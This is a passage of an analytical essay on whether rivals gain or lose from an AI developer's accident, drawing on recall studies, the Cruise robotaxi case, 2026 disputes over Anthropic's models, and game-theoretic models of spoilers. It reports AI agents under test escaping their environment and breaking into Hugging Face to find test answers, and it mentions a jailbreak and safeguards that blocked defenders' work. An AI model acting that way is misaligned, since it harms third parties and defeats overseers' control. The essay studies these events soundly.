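The same researchers looked closely at toys based on two popular characters. After the manufacturer RC2 recalled Thomas the Tank Engine trains, its Christmas sales of Thomas vehicles fell by 58.5%, and other companies' sales of Thomas vehicles fell by 42.9%. After Mattel recalled Dora the Explorer figures, other companies' sales of different kinds of Dora toys rose by more than 40%. Freedman and colleagues suggest that the results differed because most Thomas toys are trains or accessories for them, so customers can easily confuse one company's with another's, while they can easily tell a Dora umbrella from a recalled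 figure. Two cases can't settle the matter, but they fit the German car result, since rivals did better when customers could tell their products from the dangerous ones.

A scandal at one firm can lower its competitors' value even when it reveals nothing about a product. *Celebrity endorser scandals and competitor firm value* (Kleine, Friederich and Paul, 2024) examined 121 scandals over 35 years involving celebrities who advertised for companies. On average, the sponsors' competitors lost value, though less than the sponsors did, and their losses were larger in industries where firms were alike. The researchers argue that investors expect customers to switch to competitors when a problem seems peculiar to one firm, but mark down the whole industry when they see a risk that every firm shares. The analysts and investors they interviewed said that people in their business rarely study how such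 a minor event will affect each competitor. A firm that is safer than its rival may therefore get little credit from investors, at least at first.

### After a disaster

The harm an accident does to rivals can change over time. On 3 December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, used a sample of 735 firms to study how 92 much smaller accidents between 1980 and 2000 affected the shares of other companies with chemical operations. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost companies in the same branch of the industry about 0.3% of their share value over five days. Between Bhopal and the end of 1989, the loss was about 1.1%, and after that it was negligible.

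The figure for the years before Bhopal is the least reliable, because only about 4% of the observations come from that period, which probably means a handful of accidents. The later fall coincides with Responsible Care, a programme that the US chemical industry launched in response to the disaster. Members held plant tours and told local communities about the risks. Barnett and King tested whether fading memories of Bhopal explained the fall, and found that the time since the disaster did not account for it. They also found that an accident did less harm to other firms if the company responsible belonged to the programme, but that membership did not protect a company from other firms' accidents.

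Barnett and King think better communication probably explains the programme's effect, although they did not measure communication. The programme doesn't seem to have worked by making members cleaner. Earlier studies found that members cut pollution no faster than other firms, though pollution and accidents are different things.

If they are right, a programme that reassures the public without preventing accidents makes a rival's accident more profitable. It lowers q, the share of the industry-wide loss that reaches each firm, so that loss offsets less of the firm's competitive gain. An AI industry body that mainly handled public relations could have this effect unintentionally.

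New rules often follow a disaster, but their effect on rivals is hard to isolate. The toy recalls led to a new federal safety law in 2008, and Freedman and colleagues could not tell whether investors had feared lost sales or the cost of compliance. Governments sometimes impose costs on a whole industry because they can't identify who is at fault. Barnett and King give the example of the fee that the US government charged all chemical producers to clean up toxic waste dumps. They also cite a study that found that electric utility shares fell after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Utilities then mostly served fixed territories, so they had little chance of winning one another's customers but good reason to fear stricter regulation.

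A cost that falls on every firm can still favour some over others, as Salop and Scheffman's argument about raising rivals' costs predicts. Freedman and colleagues expected small toy manufacturers to bear more than their share of the industry's losses. Mattel's sales of preschool toys unrelated to its Sesame Street recall rose by 27.5%, so a large company with many products may withstand even its own recall fairly well.

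### Applying the results to AI

The conditions that decided whether rivals gained in other industries are mixed for AI. A few developers lead the market and many customers could switch between them, which favours rivals gaining. But the leading systems use similar methods, and much of the public may not distinguish between them, which favours contagion. The effect would also depend a lot on the kind of accident. If a careless employee at Birch exposed patient records, hospitals could reasonably see that as Birch's problem, but if Birch's model produced a false dose, they might wonder whether every model does the same.

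Newer research on data breaches, perhaps the closest equivalent to many AI failures, tends to find contagion, meaning that competitors lose value too. In a study of the 2013 breach at the retailer Target, summarised by EventStudyTools, about 168 other retailers lost value, and those most like Target lost more. Other work in the same overview found that losses to firms that had not been breached grew between 2006 and 2016. Recent studies of product recalls also find that competitors lose on average, but they can gain when the hazard is severe or the recalling firm responds passively, so a worse accident is not necessarily worse for everyone.

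Jindal and Slotegraaf studied 4,923 firms, across 163 industries, that had a rival go bankrupt between 1980 and 2017. When the rival failed, spending on research helped a firm's share price in concentrated industries and hurt it in unconcentrated ones, while advertising helped in fast-growing industries and hurt in slow-growing ones. Leading AI developers spend heavily on research in a concentrated, fast-growing market, so these results seem to favour them. But the research effect was small, as a typical difference in research spending was worth $4.7 million more in a concentrated industry than in an unconcentrated one.

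Measuring such effects in AI will be difficult. Freedman and colleagues tried an event study of 25 toy recalls but could not separate the effect of a firm's own recall from the effect of its competitors' recalls, because 23 of the 25 had another recall within the 21-day window. AI failures in quick succession would cause the same problem. An AI developer may also be privately held, or a small part of a company whose share price depends mainly on other products, and states have no share price.

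A rise in a rival's share price after an accident shows that investors expect the rival to earn more. That is evidence about G, the net gain from the accident, but not about the other conditions for spoiling. None of these studies tested whether firms that gained went on to obstruct safety measures.

The chemical industry's history offers some evidence of how companies act when they expect to lose from another company's accident. Barnett and King quote Dave Buzelli, a former vice president of Dow Chemical, who recalled that Bhopal had shown everyone that a company could have "the best performance in the world" and still suffer from another's accident, "so we started to work together". The nuclear industry also began policing itself after Three Mile Island. Barnett and King take no position on whether losses as small as those they measured could have motivated the chemical industry's Responsible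 Care program. They believe that companies feared larger accidents.

The studies provide the least evidence about very severe accidents. Barnett and King left Bhopal out of their calculations because it was so extreme, and the average accident they studied injured three or four employees. They also cite research by Slovic and Weber suggesting that the death toll is a poor guide to the public reaction. A train wreck that kills many people may cause little wider alarm because people understand trains, whereas a small accident in an unfamiliar technology can cause great alarm if people take it as a warning of something worse. Many people would probably see an AI accident that way, so contagion to other AI companies could be severe even if the direct damage was modest.

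## What AI accidents have done to competitors

The clearest case of an AI company's accident helping a rival comes from driverless taxis, where one of two competitors collapsed and the other grew quickly. The evidence from developers of general-purpose AI models is newer and harder to interpret.

### Cruise and Waymo

In August 2023 California regulators allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides at any hour across San Francisco. General Motors owned most of Cruise, and Waymo belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company. On 2 October a human-driven car hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her too, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. She survived with serious injuries.

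Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, partly because it believed Cruise had withheld video of the dragging. Cruise stopped driverless service across the country, its chief executive resigned, and it laid off about a quarter of its staff. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business after investing more than $10 billion in it. GM cited growing competition and the cost of expanding, so the accident may only have hastened the decision. Losing regulators' trust seems to have hurt Cruise at least as much as the collision did.

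Waymo kept its permits and was the only company left selling driverless rides in San Francisco. Its paid rides across all its cities tripled from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 150,000 in October. But Waymo was already expanding before the accident, and most of the new riders came long after Cruise had gone, so it's hard to say how many of them Cruise would have carried. The accident may also have done Waymo some harm. In February 2024 California's Public Utilities Commission put Waymo's request to expand to Los Angeles on hold for further review, but approved it on 1 March.

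The American Automobile Association's annual survey found that the share of US drivers afraid of self-driving vehicles rose from 55% in 2022 to 68% in early 2023, before the accident. It then fell to 66% in 2024 and 61% in 2025. Perhaps the accident added little to this fear because most people already distrusted the technology.

By contrast, *Managing spillover crises in the age of generative AI* (Wang and Laufer, 2025) reports that the accident led to regulatory delays for other robotaxi companies and to falls in the share prices of Waymo and Zoox. Neither company has a share price, since Alphabet owns Waymo and Amazon owns Zoox, so this account is weak evidence of contagion. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 75 driverless-vehicle incidents from 2014 to 2025 and treats the surges in media coverage after a death as short-lived,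 which fits the survey better.

Waymo was in an unusually good position. Cruise was its only direct competitor in the city, and regulators had accused Cruise of misleading them, so they had a reason to punish it alone.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A company can also lose business through a dispute with its government, and its rivals may gain much as they would from an accident. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had two such disputes in 2026. The first began when the US Defense Department asked for a contract allowing it to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic wanted exceptions for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic* (Ma, 2026) reported that on 27 February the president excluded the company from federal work and gave the department six months to phase out Anthropic's products. In early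 March the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. According to *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (Arms Control Today, 2026), this would stop the department and its contractors from using Claude in their operations.

OpenAI gained from this almost immediately. Fletcher reports that it announced a Pentagon agreement on 28 February, and The Information's *AI Agenda* reported that OpenAI seemed to have accepted at least some terms Anthropic had rejected. A judge later temporarily blocked the designation, but AI Tool Briefing's *Pentagon Bars Anthropic* reports that the Pentagon still left Anthropic out of a set of contracts on 1 May.

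Business customers behaved differently. Major partners and corporate customers told reporters they were not changing their contracts, according to Axios' *Tech companies aren't slowing relationships with Anthropic* (2026). Among US customers of Ramp, a company that manages business expenses, the share paying Anthropic rose from 24.4% in February to 30.6% in March, according to Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?*. OpenAI's share barely changed, at 35.2% in March, so Anthropic's new customers were mostly not businesses that had dropped OpenAI. In April Anthropic overtook OpenAI, rising to 34.4% while OpenAI fell to 32.3%, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026).

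Anthropic's growth does not show that the dispute helped it, because companies had been moving in large numbers to its programming tool, Claude Code, since late 2025, as Bratton reports in *Anthropic's Claude Code Reigns Despite Rising Interest in Codex, Open-Source Models*. Anthropic might have grown even faster without the designation. The contract also did OpenAI some harm. Some of its current and former employees criticised the agreement publicly, and Fletcher writes that people uninstalled ChatGPT at almost four times the usual rate for a day, though a one-day jump may involve few users.

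The dispute therefore drove away one very large customer, which had its own reasons to leave, and had no visible effect on the others. OpenAI benefited by accepting the contract, but that isn't evidence that it caused the dispute.

### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

The second quarrel concerned safety more directly. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its most powerful model, Mythos 5, with added safeguards against misuse for hacking. Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a way around some of the safeguards, and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the flaw to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary.

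On 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no effective way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the flaw as narrow and argued that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software vulnerabilities. But according to Fortune (2026), White House adviser David Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and the company had refused. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

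Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that at least five companies besides Amazon had called senior government officials before the withdrawal. Some may have been competitors, but Axios did not name them or say what they wanted. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it stood to lose from a lasting ban. Jassy also told the Treasury Secretary that he was worried about the hacking capabilities of every leading developer's models, and Herrera and Nolan found it unclear whether he expected export controls to follow. Many safety agreements would require companies to report a dangerous flaw, so the calls alone are weak evidence of the callers' motives.

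The most visible beneficiary was the Chinese developer Zhipu AI (Z.ai), which announced an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, the day after the withdrawal. Its shares closed up 32.8% on the next trading day (Chang, *Zhipu AI's stock rockets after Chinese firm launches open-source GLM-5.2 model*). Investors were reacting to both the withdrawal and the new model, which was available on a plan costing a tenth as much as Anthropic's premium ones. The stock had also risen about ninefold since January, so such a large daily gain was less unusual than it would have been for most companies. When the stock jumped again a week later, Chang and Feng linked the rise partly to a favourable forecast from JPMorgan.

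Usage figures have the same problem. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), published on a personal website, compares traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies. Anthropic's share of the text that users sent to models fell from 20.7% in the week of Fable's release to 17.6% two weeks later, while Zhipu's GLM models reached 6.7%. The article concludes that GLM took most of the share Anthropic lost.

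The article's data support a weaker conclusion. Anthropic's share was 19.1% in the week before Fable's release, so it fell by 1.5 percentage points over the month. Google lost 3.2 points over the same period and the Chinese developer DeepSeek lost 6.8, although the order did not apply to either. The article gives GLM's share in early June as zero, but its daily figures for an older GLM model imply almost 2%. A good, cheap new model could account for most of the shift. Some developers surely switched because Fable had disappeared, but they can't be distinguished in OpenRouter's totals from those who switched for other reasons, and OpenRouter is only one platform.

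Anthropic's American rivals gained less than they might have, because the government also became more cautious about them. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the government initially asked OpenAI to restrict the release of its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, until the company could give assurances about its safeguards. An official told Axios that any model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the administration. The extra scrutiny spread to another US developer, much as the damage from the Volkswagen scandal spread to other German carmakers, while Zhipu remained free to release its model.

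The damage to Anthropic seems to have been brief. Its revenue growth suffered in June, largely because of the restrictions, and then recovered, according to the press report *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users*. The settlement also led to some safety coordination. Anthropic agreed to give the government early access to new models for testing, and *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that the company would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

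### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could carry out cyberattacks. AI agents running on those models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with its public models. When Hugging Face published the disclosure on 16 July, it did not know whose models were responsible. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged five days later that the models were its own. Neither company's account suggests that a competitor was involved.

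OpenAI lost some time because it introduced strict controls on its research systems "at the cost of research velocity" and deactivated an internal prototype that had taken part in the break-in. That delay gave its rivals some lead time (T in the net-gain formula), though OpenAI did not say how much.

There is less evidence that OpenAI lost customers. The press report on Anthropic's revenue also put OpenAI's annualised revenue at more than $40 billion, up 35% in the quarter to date, and attributed the growth to the launch of GPT-5.6 in July. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models involved in the break-in, although OpenAI had reduced the model's safeguards for the test. But Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* describes OpenAI as underperforming in July, and *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* says the same of August. Both accounts could be right, because Ramp counts how many of its business customers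 pay a developer, while revenue depends on how much all customers spend.

If customers had left OpenAI because of the incident, Anthropic would have been an obvious place to go. The table shows the share of US businesses in Ramp's data that paid Anthropic. The June figure is the July figure minus the increase Ramp reported for July.

| Month (2026) | Share paying Anthropic | What happened |
|---|---|---|
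| February | 24.4% | President orders agencies to stop using Anthropic |
| March | 30.6% | Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk |
| April | 34.4% | |
| June | 42.4% | Anthropic withdraws Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| July | 43.5% | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
| August | 43.8% | |

Anthropic gained an average of 4 points a month between April and June, but only 1.1 in July and 0.3 in August. Its growth slowed just when OpenAI's accident should have helped it. The slowdown may be due to price or a market that was filling up, and an effect of a few tenths of a point would be too small to see in these figures. But the figures don't support the idea that Anthropic picked up many of OpenAI's customers.

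Anthropic was also poorly placed to present itself as the safe alternative, because it disclosed its own incidents at around the same time. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported that by early August both companies had said their models had broken into other systems. Customers comparing the two had little reason to treat the problem as OpenAI's alone.

Anthropic even drew some criticism for its part in the response. Hugging Face needed AI to analyse the attackers' commands. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Fortune (2026) later identified those models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then used Zhipu's GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines.

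This was good publicity for open-weight models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, whose business depends on such models, told Forlini that they "let us do that work without asking anyone's permission". Sacks cited the episode as a reason not to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models would perform. Both men spoke before OpenAI acknowledged its role. Hugging Face had written that the experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Delangue's company was the victim of the accident, and he had opposed restrictions on open models before it happened, so his argument is better described as advocacy than as an attempt to exploit a rival's failure.

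It is unclear whether the publicity won Zhipu many customers. Ramp found that businesses were increasingly adopting cheaper models, but the lower price is enough to explain this. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders access to its models for security work, which could reduce the advantage of open models in the next emergency.

The accident also helped people who wanted the opposite of what Sacks wanted. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* linked the accident to a letter that many AI researchers signed later in July. By September, senior figures at the leading developers were publicly calling for restraint across the industry, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

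The reaction of AI shares to those September calls is a poor test of what rivals gain from an accident. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had listed shares at the time, so investors could trade only companies connected to them, such as chipmakers, cloud providers and part-owners. A slowdown would threaten many of those companies' sales no matter which developer had the next accident. A fall in their shares would therefore show that investors expected less spending on AI, but almost nothing about how customers might move between developers.

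Share prices are more useful when two listed companies compete directly. Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen (2026), in *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions*, give the example of Intel, whose shares fell sharply in July 2020 when it announced long delays to its new chip technology, while those of its rival AMD rose. They also explain that event studies can mismeasure such effects because the benchmark index may itself respond to the news. Suppose Alder makes up half of an AI index and gains 4% because of Birch's accident, while the rest of the index doesn't move. The index rises by 2%. If Alder normally moves in line with the index, its measured abnormal return will be 2%, only half of its actual gain. This could be a serious problem in an industry with only a few large companies, and Johannesson and colleagues suggest removing the affected rivals from the index or checking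 the result against the wider market.

### Whether people blame all AI

Psychologists and marketing researchers have studied contagion by asking how people judge other AI systems after one has failed. Wang and Laufer argue that blame spreads to other companies when people readily associate them with the failed one, for instance because they are in the same industry or advertise themselves in the same way, and see the failure as a symptom of a problem they share. Wang and Laufer identify five kinds of AI crisis that people often see as symptoms of a shared problem: fake or misleading content, job losses, technical failures, breaches of privacy, and discrimination. They illustrate these with news stories, such as the criticism of other media companies after *Sports Illustrated* published AI-generated articles under invented authors' names in 2023. The stories make the argument plausible but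 don't measure how far the blame spread.

Experiments provide better evidence. In *Algorithmic Transference* (2023), Chiara Longoni, Luca Cian and Ellie Kyung ran 13 studies in which 3,724 participants read about failures in public services. Participants generalized more from one algorithm's failure to another algorithm than from one person's failure to another person. The researchers traced this to a belief that AI systems are more alike than people are.

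*The AI Double Standard* (2024), by Aikaterina Manoli, Janet Pauketat and Jacy Reese Anthis, studied moral blame in two experiments. In the first, with 720 participants, an assistant's immoral behavior made people think worse of all assistants of the same kind, about equally whether the assistant was a chatbot or a human. In the second, with 684 participants, the wrongdoer had a name and was described simply as an AI or a human. Participants still thought worse of AIs in general, but not of humans in general. If naming an AI does not keep people from blaming other AIs, a developer's well-known brand may not protect its rivals from blame either, although the experiment did not test brands.

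Contagion is hard to find in the market data on AI, although these results suggest it should be strong. Businesses kept buying from Anthropic after the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's revenue grew, and fear of driverless cars did not rise after the Cruise accident.

Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. Participants in the experiments gave opinions about systems they did not have to use or replace. A business that relies on an AI system may think worse of it and still renew the subscription, because stopping would be expensive and every alternative looks equally risky. The experiments also compared AI with humans, but a developer can gain customers from a rival's accident only if they distinguish between AI systems. Someone could distrust all AI more after an accident at Birch and still prefer Alder to Birch.

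The accidents differed from the experiments too. The Hugging Face break-in harmed another technology company, and most of OpenAI's customers lost nothing. A failure that injured many customers' patients or emptied the customers' bank accounts would be a much better test of whether blame spreads, but none of these cases was nearly that harmful.

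## How one incident can break trust between willing partners

When a company has an accident, its partners in a safety agreement have to decide whether it was bad luck or a sign that the company isn't complying. Political scientists have studied a similar decision in peace processes, where a single bombing may end negotiations that leaders on both sides want to succeed.

### Kydd and Walter's model

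Andrew Kydd and Barbara Walter's *Sabotaging the Peace* (2002) uses game theory to explain why extremist violence derails some peace processes and not others. In their model, a government negotiates with the moderate leaders of an opposing movement while extremists in that movement want the talks to fail. The government doesn't know whether the moderates will honour an agreement or use its concessions to resume the fight from a better position. It is also unsure how well the moderates can control the extremists.

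The extremists are too weak to impose their will by force, so they attack to change what the government believes. Kydd and Walter explain in *The Strategies of Terrorism* (2006) that the government can't easily observe how hard the moderates are trying to stop the violence, so it judges them mainly by whether attacks happen. Promises count for little, because untrustworthy moderates would make the same ones. After an attack, the government compares how likely the attack would have been with trustworthy moderates and with untrustworthy ones, and adjusts its trust in them. If trust falls too low, it abandons the agreement.

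The main result is that attacks damage trust most when the government thinks the moderates are strong, because it then suspects that they could have prevented the attack and chose not to. Weak moderates would fail to stop some attacks even if they were sincere, so an attack reveals little about their intentions.

A simplified version of this reasoning needs only Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence:

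p′ = (p × a) / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Here p is the belief before the incident that the partner is trustworthy, and p′ is that belief afterwards. A trustworthy partner lets an incident happen with probability a, and an untrustworthy one does so with probability b. A stronger partner has a lower a.

Suppose a party gains B from the agreement if its partner is trustworthy and loses L if the partner exploits it. If p′ is the probability that the partner is trustworthy, staying is worthwhile only if p′ × B is greater than (1 − p′) × L, so p′ must be above L / (B + L). When B and L are equal, this threshold is 0.5.

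Suppose Alder has separate safety agreements with Birch and Cedar, and initially thinks each has a 0.7 probability of being trustworthy. An untrustworthy partner would let an incident happen with probability 0.5. Birch is highly capable, so if it is trustworthy the probability is only 0.1. Cedar is weaker, and even a trustworthy Cedar would let one happen with probability 0.4. After one incident at each company, Alder's beliefs are:

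Birch: 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.15) ≈ 0.32

Cedar: 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.15) ≈ 0.65

With a threshold of 0.5, Alder leaves its agreement with Birch and keeps the one with Cedar. The agreement with Birch would have survived only if Alder's initial trust in Birch had been above 0.83. The agreement with Cedar would last until a fourth incident, if Alder treated each incident as separate evidence.

Birch's strength helps it in a period when there is no incident. Alder's trust in Birch then rises from 0.7 to 0.81, but its trust in Cedar rises only to 0.74. If Alder would lose twice as much by being exploited as it stands to gain, the threshold is 0.67, and a single incident ends both agreements.

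### How well the model fits the evidence

The Israeli-Palestinian peace process is the model's main test case. Hamas, which opposed the process, carried out attacks around the signing of three agreements in 1993 and 1994, but the attacks did not stop the process. Israelis did not think Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, could prevent all violence. In 1994, only 35% believed his organisation could control terrorism even after it took over Gaza and Jericho.

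In January 1996 Arafat won the first Palestinian election with 88% of the vote. Hamas began a series of bombings the next month, Israeli support for the peace process fell sharply, and the governing Labour party lost the election in May. Kydd and Walter argue that Arafat's victory had convinced Israelis he was strong enough to stop the attacks, so when the bombings happened they concluded he was unwilling to stop them.

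The sequence fits the model, but more had changed than Arafat's apparent strength. The 1996 bombings were Hamas's most sustained campaign until then, whereas its 1994 attacks had mainly targeted settlers in the occupied territories and left most Israelis unaffected. Some observers also saw the 1996 attacks as revenge for Israel's assassination of a Hamas bomb-maker. The political scientist Eric Budd makes a broader challenge, according to a review published by the LSE. He attributes the collapse of the peace process largely to the imbalance of power between the two sides, the unclear wording of the agreements and the moderates' ambivalence.

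The Wye agreement of October 1998 is perhaps better evidence that information matters. Hamas launched ten attacks in the months before it, but Arafat and Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, still signed. The agreement made Israeli withdrawals conditional on Palestinian security measures, which the CIA would monitor, so Israel would have some evidence of Arafat's efforts besides the number of attacks. Netanyahu was also under pressure from voters who wanted the talks to resume, so monitoring doesn't fully explain why he signed.

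Braithwaite, Foster and Sobek (2010) later tested part of the argument statistically in *Ballots, Bargains, and Bombs*, using the timing of fatal attacks in Israel from 1970 to 2007. Their results suggest that violent groups saw the periods before negotiations and towards the end of electoral cycles as good times to strike. This supports the idea that extremists time their attacks deliberately, but the researchers didn't test whether attacks do more harm when the moderates look strong.

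In *Terrorism, Spoilers, and the Barriers to Resolving Civil Wars*, Young summarises a study with Michael Findley that used evidence from civil wars in many countries and found that terrorism can effectively undermine peace and restart conflict. It is hard to rule out that some fragile settlements attract terrorism because they are already failing. The finding also doesn't test the prediction about strong and weak moderates.

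Violence sometimes has the opposite effect. In *Negotiations Amidst Violence*, Höglund (2004) examined six major incidents during peace talks in Guatemala, South Africa and Sri Lanka. Four led to a crisis in the talks, but two seemed to strengthen the peace process. In June 1992, after a massacre of its supporters in Boipatong, the African National Congress (ANC) broke off negotiations with the South African government for months. When a right-wing extremist murdered the popular ANC leader Chris Hani in April 1993, the parties continued towards the 1994 election. Höglund argues that violence can increase mistrust, but can also remind negotiators of what they will face if the talks fail.

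Höglund also points out that talks can stop because a partner seems either unwilling to keep the peace or unable to enforce it. This complicates the prediction that agreements with weak partners survive incidents better. Alder may be sure that Cedar means well and still decide that an agreement is worth very little if Cedar can't control its own models. This lowers B in the formula, which raises the threshold.

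Leaders may also walk out because of opposition on their own side. After a suicide bomber killed the Sri Lankan presidential candidate Gamini Dissanayake in October 1994, the government suspended talks with the Tamil Tigers, partly because of severe internal criticism. Similarly, Alder's chief executive might still trust Birch after an accident but be unable to persuade the board.

People's response to violence also depends on whom they blame for it. A survey experiment tested this with 1,466 people in Colombia in 2022, six years after the government's peace agreement with the FARC, the country's largest rebel group. Some participants read only a news report about rising violence, while others also read about either rebel commanders who had broken the agreement or the government's failure to carry it out. The news report alone had no clear effect on support for peace agreements. Also reading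 about the rebel commanders reduced support for a deal with another armed group, the ELN, by about a sixth of a standard deviation, a modest effect. The drop was larger in areas the FARC had once controlled.

The information about the government was meant to shift blame away from the FARC rebels, but participants who read it also became less confident that the rebels were complying. In an earlier experiment, cues from politicians about the contents of a peace agreement seemed to outweigh factual information from the interviewers. Using an incident to discredit an agreement may therefore be easier than defending the agreement afterwards. These experiments measured public opinion, though, and negotiators usually know more than the public and have more to lose.

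### Incidents with no extremist behind them

AI developers in a safety agreement would face similar uncertainty about one another. Suppose Alder, Birch and Cedar exchange confidential failure reports, and a newspaper publishes one of Cedar's. Cedar can't tell whether Alder or Birch leaked the report on purpose, was careless with it or suffered a break-in. If Birch has a reputation for excellent security, Cedar may doubt that Birch was merely careless.

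If someone exaggerates a harmless test failure at Birch into a loss of control over its model, Birch's partners may decide that no careful developer would have allowed it. Birch can publish a correction, but the Colombian results suggest that it might not restore much trust.

A real accident can do the same damage even if nobody wants to undermine the agreement. If Birch assures its partners that its models cannot get out of a test environment and one then does, Birch will look dishonest, whereas it might only have looked unlucky if it had warned them of the risk. Honest developers therefore have a reason not to overstate their control over their systems. But a developer that plans to cheat also has a reason to say in advance that its control is weak.

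The analogy with peace processes is weakest here because most AI incidents have no extremist behind them. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, came from OpenAI's own testing. Arafat did not command Hamas, so a Hamas bombing was only indirect evidence about him. But Birch builds its own models and chooses their safeguards, so a failure reveals more about how careful it is and may justify a greater loss of trust.

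Extremists also give negotiators a reason to stay, since walking out would give the extremists what they want. An accident provides no common enemy, although fear of the next one can still bring companies together, as it did in the chemical industry after Bhopal. The timing of an accident is also weaker evidence of intent than the timing of an attack. Extremists may choose to attack just before a signing, but if AI failures are frequent, some will happen then by chance.

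The model would fit better if a defence ministry leaked damaging material to stop an agreement that its own government wanted, or if employees did the same to their company. The other side would then have to judge whether the leadership could have prevented the leak, much as Israelis had to judge whether Arafat could have prevented attacks.

Trust can also collapse without any extremists, even when both groups were willing to cooperate from the start. *Cycles of Distrust* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2012) models two groups that take turns to act, where a cooperative action is occasionally mistaken for a hostile one. The group that sees it can't rule out that the other side is always hostile, so it responds with hostility, which the other side takes as evidence of bad intentions.

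Suppose Alder believes there is a 0.3 probability that Birch is hostile. Alder also assumes that a hostile partner always acts badly and that a cooperative partner's actions look bad one time in ten. After one bad signal, Alder's probability that Birch is hostile rises to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1), or about 0.81. Alder then stops sharing its failure reports, and Birch, which did nothing wrong, concludes that Alder is cheating.

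In the model, such spirals eventually end. Once a conflict has lasted long enough, each side realises that it may well have begun with a mistake, so continued hostility is no longer strong evidence of the other's intentions, and one of them tries cooperating again. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that the spiral would not develop if both sides could see the full history, because neither would mistake the other's retaliation for aggression. AI developers could keep a shared record of who withheld which reports and when. Without one, trust might take a long time to recover, and competitors could release several new AI models in the meantime.

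### Accident, negligence or sabotage

A failed training run could be due to a software error, a skipped check or a deliberate intrusion, and the visible result may be the same. The developer holds most of the evidence but may not want to share it, because it could expose commercial or military secrets. A developer that neglected its safeguards would also rather blame a saboteur, and a real saboteur would want the failure to look like bad luck. Negligence can be especially hard to prove, because investigators have to establish what the developer knew beforehand and which precautions were reasonable.

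Governments would face the same problem under more pressure. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US national security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Establishing who or what was responsible proved key to shaping the international response.

A technical investigation may still leave a lot of doubt about whether a failure was sabotage. Suppose 5% of serious failures are sabotage, and investigators find signs of an intrusion in 80% of those cases and in 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 failures, they would find such signs in 40 cases of sabotage and 95 cases of something else, so only about 30% of the failures with signs of an intrusion would be sabotage. If 20% of all failures were sabotage, that share would rise to about 67%.

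How often states believe sabotage happens therefore matters a great deal, and some proposals would make sabotage a standing threat. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, which they compare to nuclear deterrence. If one state made an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says the methods could range from cyberattacks to destroying data centres, but that the threat alone might persuade countries to restrain themselves.

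A state that carried out this threat would not necessarily be a spoiler, because it would be attacking a project rather than an agreement and might be enforcing a limit that both sides had accepted. But open threats of sabotage would make sabotage a more believable explanation for any failure, including an accident. Training runs also fail for ordinary reasons, so a covert attack could pass for an accident. That uncertainty might make covert sabotage less likely to provoke retaliation, but it would also make it harder for an innocent state to clear itself.

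Keeping sabotage secret also conflicts with using it to deter a rival. A target that mistakes sabotage for an accident loses time but doesn't learn that its rival objects to what it is doing. If the target recognises the sabotage, it may retaliate, possibly against the wrong state.

Critics of MAIM have mostly questioned whether states could see enough of one another's progress to know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal acknowledges. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* concludes that stability would require each side to be able to see enough of the other's work and to sabotage it. A state that overestimated a rival's progress might attack a project that posed no threat.

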